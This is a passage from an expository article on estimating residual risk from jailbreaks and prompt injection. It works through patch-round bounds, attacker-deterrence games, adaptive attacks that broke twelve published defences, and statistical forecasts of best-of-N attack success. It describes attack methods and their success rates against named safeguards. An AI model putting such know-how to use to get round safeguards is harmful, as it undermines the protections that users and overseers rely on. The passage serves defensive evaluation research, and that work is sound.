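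The closest result to Vassilev's claim about finite rules is in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which proves that a finite blacklist of programs always misses some dangerous ones because there are infinitely many of them. But this result applies to lists of individual items, whereas a single rule, such as the ban on "bomb", can cover infinitely many inputs. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from the same measure of complexity as Vassilev and reaches a narrower conclusion. Any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must fail to certify some very complex cases that comply. These errors are on the safe side, since the verifier withholds approval from something harmless.

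Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct as stated, it would not quantify residual risk. Suppose that one prompt in 10^30 defeats a set of safeguards. An attacker guessing blindly at a billion prompts a second would need about 32 trillion years to try that many. If one prompt in 1,000 works, the same attacker succeeds almost at once. A successful prompt exists in both cases, and Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find one. NIST's announcement advises developers to keep red teaming, update their safeguards, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and this advice does not depend on the proof. The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

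### A bound for safeguards that improve

Majumdar and Chavan analyse this kind of updating. They divide time into rounds. In each round, testers or users report some successful attacks, and the developer repairs them before the next round begins. The attack surface contains a fixed number N of possible attacks. The theorem needs three conditions:

- Every attack that is still open has at least a chance ε of turning up in the next round, whatever has happened before.
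- The repair for a reported attack works by the start of the next round.
- Later updates do not undo earlier repairs.

Consider a single attack. It has at most a 1 − ε chance of remaining open through the first round. If it does, it again has at most a 1 − ε chance of remaining open through the second, and so on. After t rounds, the chance that it is still open is at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds do not have to be independent, because the first condition guarantees a chance of at least ε after every possible history. The chance that at least one of the N attacks is open cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, so

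P(any attack still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

Adding the chances in this way is valid even if attacks tend to stay open together.

Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, each with a 0.001 chance of turning up in a round, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance that any remains. The developer then needs 10,000 × 0.999^t to be no more than 0.01, which gives

t ≥ ln(1,000,000) / −ln(0.999) ≈ 13.816 / 0.0010005 ≈ 13,809 rounds

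With one round a day, this takes almost 38 years. With one an hour, it takes about 19 months.

| Rounds completed | Average number still open, at most | Chance that any is open, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,677 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 67 | 100% |
| 9,206 | 1 | 100% |
| 11,500 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 13,809 | 0.01 | 1% |

For the first 9,205 rounds, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it provides no information about complete coverage. The average number of open attacks falls throughout these rounds, but this may not help much against an attacker who needs only one. Suppose 67 attacks are open and each round of the attacker's search has a 0.001 chance of finding any given one, the same as a round of the developer's testing. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about a 6.5% chance of finding at least one in a single round.

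If ε stays at 0.001, the number of attacks has little effect on how many rounds the developer needs. Making N a thousand times larger would add only about 6,900 rounds, an increase of about 50%. But keeping ε at 0.001 becomes unrealistic as the attack surface grows.

### How small the chance of discovery must be

Majumdar and Chavan treat ε as given. A short calculation that is not in their paper shows how small it has to be. Suppose that testing produces at most k reports of open attacks in a round. The average number of open attacks reported is the sum of their individual chances of turning up. With M attacks open, each with a chance of at least ε, this sum is at least M × ε, and it cannot exceed k. It follows that

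ε ≤ k / M

At the start, when all N attacks may be open, ε is at most k/N. In the worked example, an ε of 0.001 with 10,000 open attacks requires being able to find and repair ten different attacks a round.

On a larger attack surface, a developer who blocks prompts one at a time can't finish in any practical amount of time, even if every repair works and lasts. Suppose there are a trillion open attacks and the developer can repair 1,000 a round. Then ε is at most one in a billion, and the formula requires about 32 billion rounds to reach the 1% target. At one round a minute, that takes about 61,000 years. Even if testers never reported the same attack twice, the developer would need a billion rounds, or about 1,900 years. The number of possible text attacks could be far larger than a trillion. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different twenty-word sequences, and if only one in 10^40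 of those worked as an attack, there would be 10^20 attacks.

The first condition also fails if testers would never think of some attack, because that attack's chance of discovery is zero. Majumdar and Chavan note that making automated tests more varied does not establish the condition. The chance of discovering an attack may also shrink over time as testers turn to other things. If the chance in round t is 1/(t + 1), someone is certain to find the attack eventually. If it is 1/(t + 1)², the chance that nobody ever finds it is 50%, even though testing never stops.

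Reports of real incidents can supply some of the missing discoveries. But they arrive only after an attack has succeeded, so the repair prevents a repeat but not the first harm.

### Repairs that cover a whole family

A developer who cannot repair attacks one by one needs repairs that stop many at once, as a new compiler would in Anderson's example of software bugs. Majumdar and Chavan model this by grouping the attacks into m families, each of which a single repair can close. Let ηᵢ be the chance that a round turns up at least one open attack from family i. If one report is enough to close the whole family, the same reasoning as before gives

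P(any attack still open after t rounds) ≤ (1 − η₁)^t + … + (1 − η_m)^t

The number of individual attacks no longer appears. For example, suppose there are 10,000 attacks and each round of testing draws one at random. If each repair stops only the attack drawn, the developer needs about 98,000 rounds on average to close them all, and most of those rounds draw attacks that are already closed. If the attacks form 100 families of 100 and each repair closes a whole family, the average falls to about 519 rounds.

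The number of rounds needed then depends mainly on the family that testers are least likely to meet. Suppose that 99 families each have a 10% chance of turning up in a round and one has a 0.01% chance. The developer can reduce the chance that any of the 99 remains open to 1% within 88 rounds, but needs about 46,000 rounds to reach 1% for the last family. An adaptive attacker has good reason to search for the families that testers rarely meet.

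Repairs can also fail. If a repair has only a half chance of closing its family, whatever happened before, the developer can replace ηᵢ with ηᵢ/2 in the formula, which roughly doubles the wait for families that are hard to find. This substitution works only if a failed repair leaves earlier protection intact, which is hard to guarantee with language models. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which fine-tuning (additional training on new examples) disrupted a model's safety training.

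They propose that developers keep a growing collection of past attacks and rerun it before each update. The collection should also include harmless requests that the system must answer, so that a developer cannot pass the test by blocking everything. If a model's answers vary, the developer needs to repeat each attack many times. To be 95% confident that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer would need to see 299 independent attempts fail in a row. Passing the test shows that the system still blocks the attacks in the collection, but not that it blocks similar attacks missing from it.

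### When the surface keeps growing

The bound assumes a fixed set of attacks, but developers keep giving AI systems longer inputs and more tools. Each change can make new attacks possible, as new code does in software. Majumdar and Chavan prove a weaker result for this case. If every attack has some fixed chance of being discovered each round once it becomes possible, and repairs work and last, then the developer will eventually block each one, though there may never be a time when all of them are blocked.

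Suppose two new attacks become possible in each round and the developer closes the oldest open one. The thousandth attack becomes possible in round 500, and the developer closes it in round 1,000. By then, another 1,000 are open. The developer eventually closes every attack, but the number of open attacks keeps rising.

Vassilev asserts that at every moment some attack works, and Majumdar and Chavan prove that every attack eventually stops working for good. Both statements can be true on an infinite attack surface. On a finite surface with lasting repairs, the second implies that the first eventually fails, because no attack works once the developer has made the last repair. Vassilev's claim is usually more relevant to residual risk at a given moment, since an attacker needs only one attack that works at that moment.

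### Experiments on whether repairs generalise

Experiments are needed to tell whether one report is enough to block a whole family of jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence in *Rapid Response*, which tested how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing very few examples. They used six attack strategies against three language models of the time, each with a classifier checking its inputs. For each strategy, they took a successful example and had another language model write many imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then tried five ways of updating the defence with the example and its imitations.

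The best method was to fine-tune the classifier. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the classifier had not seen. Each test used 100 harmful requests per strategy. A method that wrote text-matching rules also did well on the original strategies but considerably worse on the variants, as one would expect if the rules captured an attack's wording more than its purpose. Fine-tuning increased refusals of harmless requests only slightly, although Peng and colleagues caution that this was partly because they had trained the classifier on similar harmless requests.

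A reduction by a factor of 15 is large, but attacks from the same family can still succeed. If a variant originally succeeded in half of all attempts, it would still succeed in about 3.3%, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. Peng and colleagues also prepared the variants themselves, so no attacker was adapting to the updated defence. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, without which none of these repairs can begin.

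Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, ran a later test with attackers that did adjust. In their system, a judge (here another copy of the same model) decides after each task whether the result was harmful. If it was, the system writes a general rule about what went wrong and adds it to a library that the model consults in later tasks. The system does not retrain the model. Two automated attackers then queried the defended models and revised their prompts based on the responses, with a fixed number of queries per harmful request. The table gives the attack success rates.

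| Model and attacker | No defence | Best of four other defences | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

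The learned rules did best in every row, by a wide margin on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model most open to attack, but often by a small one on the other two models. The average attack success rate was not close to zero in any row. Each test began with an empty library, so the averages include attacks that succeeded before the system had learned much, and the final rates may be lower. The system cannot learn from a harmful result that its judge misses. Le and colleagues also cite research in which attackers planted false experiences in systems that learn in this way, so a repair mechanism can add to the attack surface.

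The same experiments show that testing against fixed attacks can be misleading. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the widely used classifier Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, which could revise its prompts, the classifier cut the attack success rate only from 98.0% to 97.9%.

Together, the two studies are good evidence that repairs also work against attacks other than the ones that prompted them. The bound for families requires more, namely that the repair made after one report blocks a whole family of attacks, and the studies are not evidence of that. Neither study estimates how likely testers are to encounter each family.

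### Making an attack unprofitable

If some attacks are always open, a developer may still be able to make searching for them a losing business. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding and repairing vulnerabilities, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The model follows a single vulnerability and uses these quantities, with time in days:

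- m is the defender's discovery rate. If m is 0.025 a day, the defender takes 40 days on average to find and fix the vulnerability, provided that the attacker does not find it first.
- μ is the repair rate after a successful attack. If μ is 1 a day, a compromise lasts one day on average.
- a is the amount of effort the attacker puts into searching, and c_A is the cost of one unit of effort.
- r is the attacker's discovery rate for each unit of effort.
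- v is the attacker's gain for each day that the compromise lasts.

The attacker finds vulnerabilities at rate ra and the defender at rate m, so the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). A win is worth v/μ on average, the daily gain multiplied by the average number of days. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a

When a is very small, the chance of winning is about ra/m. The first units of effort then bring in vr/(μm) each and cost c_A each. Later units bring in less, because the attacker's chance of winning rises ever more slowly. If the first unit does not pay for itself, no amount of effort will. The attacker therefore stays away when

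m × μ ≥ vr/c_A

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, which Majumdar and Chavan call θ. If the product of the defender's two rates falls short of it, and the attacker chooses the most profitable amount of effort, the chance of compromise is

1 − √(mμ/θ)

Suppose the attacker gains $1,000 a day from a compromise, and each unit of effort costs $100 and adds 0.01 a day to the attacker's discovery rate. The threshold for deterrence is then 1,000 × 0.01/100 = 0.1. If the defender's discovery rate is 0.025 a day and the repair rate is 1 a day, their product is 0.025, a quarter of the threshold. The chance of compromise is one minus the square root of a quarter, or 50%. The attacker buys 2.5 units of effort for $250 and expects a profit of $250.

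The defender could deter this attacker by finding vulnerabilities four times as fast, in 10 days on average instead of 40. Ending a compromise four times as fast, in six hours, or doubling both rates would have the same effect. Doubling the discovery rate alone would reduce the chance of compromise to about 29%. Real repair times depend on how quickly the developer can notice and respond to an attack.

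Attacks can increase even as the defence improves. If the discovery rate in this example had started at 0.01 a day, the attacker would have put in about 2.2 units of effort and had a 68% chance of success. When the defender raises the rate to 0.025, the attacker searches harder to compensate but succeeds less often.

Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, the cheapest plan overall leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise. In another, adding investment in repair leaves the chance of compromise at 58% but cuts the expected time under compromise by more than half. They chose these numbers for illustration, not from data on real attacks.

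The condition is reliable only if the defender accurately estimates the attacker's potential gain. An attacker who values a compromise at $100,000 a day instead of $1,000 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 10, and the defender may not know that such an attacker exists. A published jailbreak also makes r much larger for everyone who reads about it, until the developer blocks it.

Finally, the model assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the length of the compromise. This suits a thief who uses stolen access to a computer, but not someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions and keeps them after the developer has repaired the safeguard. If the gain is a fixed amount V that arrives at once, V replaces v/μ in the attacker's profit and the condition becomes

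m ≥ Vr/c_A

The result no longer depends on the repair rate. With a V of $1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the defender has to find vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.1 a day, and responding faster after a successful attack does nothing to deter that attacker.

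## What a limited test says about an attacker with more attempts

Developers have to get the numbers for such calculations from tests of limited length. A real attacker may continue for longer, or adapt to the defence in ways the testers did not. Statistical methods can partly correct for a test that stopped too early, but not for testers who used the wrong attacks, and published evaluations have been badly wrong for this reason.

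### Twelve defences tested again

Many evaluations are static, meaning that testers run a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with adaptive ones. They attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods adjusted to each defence.

Three of the twelve defences add protective instructions to the model's prompt. Three retrain the model on examples of known attacks, and four use a separate classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The last two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, but most address prompt injection.

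Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of automated attacker. One followed gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress against the defence. The third ran an evolutionary search, in which a language model kept modifying the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also took part as attackers, through an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

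The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The search raised the attack success rate against one model retrained to resist prompt injection from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a well-known jailbreak defence. The table shows the search results for two of the underlying models on a common set of prompt-injection scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

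| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
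| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so the static test could not show whether any of the defences helped. The search showed that some did, most clearly Spotlighting and PIGuard. PIGuard also resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini more often too. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

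Successful searches were usually quick, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. Knowing how the defence worked also helped. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full details. A developer who reports only the lower figure is assuming that the design will stay secret.

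Human participants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Individual human submissions often had a low success rate. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without a defence. By the formula for repeated attempts, a rate of 0.4% gives an even chance of at least one success after about 173 independent submissions. MELON therefore made this attack take considerably more work, but a crowd could still make that many attempts.

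The study by Nasr and colleagues is strong evidence against static testing, but it does not show that every possible defence fails. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They followed the original benchmarks for several defences, so the rates are not all comparable. They also left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios.

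Researchers working on image classifiers learned the same lesson before 2021. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. But for image classifiers, algorithms that needed little compute broke defences more reliably than any person could, so evaluators could automate a strong test. Evaluators of language models still lack an equally good algorithm.

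### Adaptation or repetition

An adaptive attacker can change its approach and also makes more attempts than a static test does, and these two advantages are easy to confuse. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, covers 21 scenarios in which an attacking model could read the defending model's replies and adapt, while the defender remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The attack success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% within fifteen rounds.

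Repetition alone might produce much of this apparently large benefit from adapting. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the benchmark would need a comparison in which the attacker makes fifteen attempts without seeing any replies.

The benchmark gives clearer evidence that the choice of attacker matters. Pooling three attacking models gave Jain and colleagues up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model found. Averages also hid large differences between defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4.

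### What no successes can show

Repetition without adaptation is simple enough to analyse exactly, starting with a test in which every attempt fails. In the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The same calculation gave the 299 failures in a row that a developer needs to show that an old attack, when rerun, succeeds less than 1% of the time.

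A clean test gives rather little assurance against a second effort of the same size. If p is exactly at the limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of at least one success, because the limit was defined by a 5% chance that all n attempts fail.

To show that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, testers have to make far more attempts than the attacker can. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 attempts. If testers made 10,000 attempts without success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could still be as high as 26%. With 100,000 failed attempts, that upper limit falls to 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 298,000.

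Like the Good–Turing estimate, the rule covers only attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one request in 200 always gets through, and testers try 300 randomly chosen requests once each. They have a 22% chance of missing every weak request, in which case they will report an upper limit of 1%. That limit is correct for the average request, but an attacker who knows a weak request will succeed at the first attempt.

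A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one safe response is only a single sample of what it might say. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took the hundred most likely openings of a model's response to each prompt and sampled a hundred continuations from each. For some prompts, no continuation of the most likely opening was harmful, but at least half the continuations of another opening were. They warn that finding no harmful results in a finite sample does not mean there is no risk. By the rule of three, a hundred harmless continuations still allow a harm rate of about 3%.

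Testers can overstate n as well. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts count separately only if they differ, which requires some randomness in the attack, the model or the defence. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 means few responses were repeats.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

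When some attempts do succeed, evaluators can try to forecast what more attempts would achieve. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied an attack that keeps trying random variations of a request until one works. Across many models, the attack success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b must be fitted for each model and attack. When the ASR is near 100%, the left-hand side is approximately the share of requests that remain unbroken, so the law implies that this share falls as a power of N. The same work used a tenth of the samples to forecast results with the curve.

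Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain where such a curve could come from. Their method, SABER, starts from the fact that some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular request. For that request, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of this probability across all requests.

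SABER assumes that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). The exact share of requests unbroken after N attempts is then

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is approximately a constant multiplied by N^(−α).

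The exponent depends on the hardest requests. After N attempts, the attacker has succeeded on most requests with θ well above 1/N, so most of those that remain have θ of about 1/N or less. For small x, the share of a Beta distribution below x is roughly proportional to x^α. Setting x = 1/N shows that the share of requests remaining is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 50, the average chance of success is about 1% per attempt. The table compares the share of requests still unbroken under these values with the share if every request had a chance of exactly 1%.

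| Attempts on each request | Unbroken if every request has p = 1% | Unbroken if α = 0.5 and β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 7.0% |

After ten attempts, the two cases are hard to tell apart. After 1,000, more than a fifth of the requests in the mixed case remain unbroken, while hardly any do in the uniform case. The unbroken requests in the mixed case are harder to break than average, so the next attempt on one of them has, on average, about a 0.05% chance of success, down from about 1% for the first attempt.

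Such variation does not protect against an attacker who would accept any harmful answer. If the attacker picks a new request at random each time, every attempt has the average chance of success, about 1%, so at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

The larger α is, the faster the unbroken share falls as the attacker makes more attempts. To halve that share, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is twice as many attempts if α is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5 and about 76 times as many if it is 0.16. Feng and colleagues remark that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small.

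One attack can therefore do worse than another in a short test and better in a long one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues fitted α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 to an attack called ADV-LLM, and α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 to random changes in the text. Those values imply average success rates of about 27% and 15% per attempt. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

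### How accurate the forecasts are

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set. They used all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated judges of success. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then used SABER to forecast the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 of those attempts per request.

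The method fits α to the number of successes on each request. It then starts from the share left unbroken after the n attempts in the test, and forecasts the share after N:

unbroken after N ≈ unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

If 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the forecast is that 25% × 0.1^0.37, or about 10.7%, will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

The forecasts missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, missed by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as 3%, which would make at least one success in 1,000 attempts nearly certain.

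SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. In one case, based on 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the random text changes would succeed on 95% of the requests against Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts. The true number was 484. In two other cases, it predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 320 and 223.

An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but most of the errors understate the risk. The forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one. A small error in the success rate can also be large relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken. In the worst case, SABER forecast a success rate of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, so it put the unbroken share at 17.5% instead of 11.4%. A developer who relied on that forecast would overestimate the number of safe requests by about half.

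The test also extrapolated by only a factor of ten. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million would depend far more on the Beta assumption, because the result would depend mainly on requests whose chance of success is too small for the test to measure. Statistical checks found that the Beta distribution fitted nine of the twelve combinations acceptably. The other three tended to have too many requests that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded for the distribution to fit.

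A Beta distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually, but some requests might never break, for instance because a filter reliably blocks them. Feng and colleagues extend the model by supposing that a fraction π of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Limited data can rarely show which version applies, because 100 failures in a row are almost as likely when the true chance of success per attempt is one in 10,000 as when it is zero.

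*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that attack success under repeated sampling does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that, at very large N, the power law gives way to a faster, exponential approach to complete success. According to *Escaping Alignment*, this change may come from the limited size of the test sets. In a set of 159 requests, for example, each request is 0.6% of the total. Once attacks have succeeded on all but a few requests, the curve depends on those few and is a poor guide to harmful requests in general.

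It is usually better to test more requests than to make more attempts per request. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. But the fitted values describe only the set of requests tested, and another set would need its own test.

### Rare failures across many users

A developer may care more about the worst of the millions of different prompts that users will send than about repeated attempts at one request. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this worst case from a small sample of prompts. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny probability provides information that a test recording only success or failure would not.

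They observed that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger. Their forecast transforms each probability p into −log(−log p), fits a straight line to the ten highest values, and extends the line to larger samples. This method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. Extending the line shrinks it by another third with each further factor of ten, which gives about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have shown no failures.

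Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts asking for information about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

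The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and note that real ones may adjust to the model. Their forecasts are therefore better suited to estimating what a developer would see with a hundred times as much of the same kind of traffic than to predicting what a single determined person will do.

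### Counting cost instead of attempts

An attempt is also a poor unit of effort, because one kind of attack may need a thousand times as much compute per attempt as another. *TRACE* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the average budget spent on each target by the attack success rate, which gives the expected budget per success. If an attacker uses 20 queries on each request and succeeds on 10% of them, each success takes 200 queries on average. Dividing the expected budget per success with a defence by the same quantity without it measures how much the defence helped.

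Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those of the target model, any attacking model and the judge. They then calculated the average amount of computing an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. The table gives some of their results, in trillions of operations, for attacks limited to ten steps.

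| Model | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, early safety training | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

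The gradient-based attack took twenty times as much work against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the template attack, so a developer who tested only the gradient-based one might overestimate how much safer larger models are. The work factor is set by the successful attack that requires the least work, which was the template attack in every row.

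Further training did not always make a model harder to break. Breaking the final version of Tulu 3 with templates took about half as much computing as breaking the version after early safety training. Extra safety training on Qwen3 4B somewhat increased the computing needed for two attacks but reduced it for the gradient-based one. After that training, the computing needed varied about fivefold between categories of harm and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

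The attacks took very little computing time in absolute terms. Running the templates against 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds a request. The gradient-based attack took one to three minutes a request. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small, freely available models and did not adapt the attacks to any defence, so these figures do not apply to leading commercial systems. They also exclude the human effort of inventing the attack, which may be the largest part of the work when the defence is new.

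*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a reusable universal jailbreak. It assumes an attacker who cheaply screens a fixed pool of candidate attacks, then confirms the promising ones. The cost depends on the price of a query, the share of candidates that work and the number of trials needed to show that an attack is reliable. This estimate is closer to what a developer wants to know, because others can copy a reusable attack. But it applies only to that pool, and an attacker with a better candidate from elsewhere would pay less.

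### Why a new attack escapes the forecast

All these methods extrapolate from measurements of known attacks. SABER's α is specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and switching to a different attack can matter far more than any number of extra attempts.

In Feng and colleagues' own data, ADV-LLM had broken 75% of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts. With its fitted α of 0.16, it would need several million attempts on each request to reach 93%. Jailbreak-R1, another of the three attacks, reached 93% in 50 attempts on the same model and requests, with the same judge. Someone who had tested only ADV-LLM could have forecast its progress quite accurately and still have overestimated the number of attempts an attacker would need to reach 93% by a factor of tens of thousands.

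An upper limit from a test with no successful attacks can fail in the same way. The static attack in Nasr and colleagues' study never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without a defence. If that result rests on the 80 scenarios they used for the search, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7%. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The limit would be calculated correctly, but it would apply only to further use of the static attack, and the search was a different attack.

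More samples of the old attack would not have revealed this, because they contain no information about attacks nobody has tried. Timed searches by skilled people, such as those Davies described, are better evidence of how soon a new attack might appear.

An attacker can always use the known attack, so a forecast based on it gives a minimum for the attacker's success rate. If SABER accurately predicts that a public attack will break 80% of requests within 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can make that many attempts can break at least 80%. Such a forecast may be enough to show that a system is unsafe, but a low forecast can't show that it is safe, because the attacker may know a better attack.

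## A stack of seven safeguards and the Swiss cheese model

A developer who fears an unknown attack can add more safeguards, hoping that one will stop what another misses. This lowers the residual risk less if the safeguards fail on the same attacks. Engineers often explain layered defence with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason published to explain accidents. In the model, each layer of protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it. A 2026 study measured a stack of seven AI safeguards and found that only one did much to stop the main attack.

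### Reason's model of accidents

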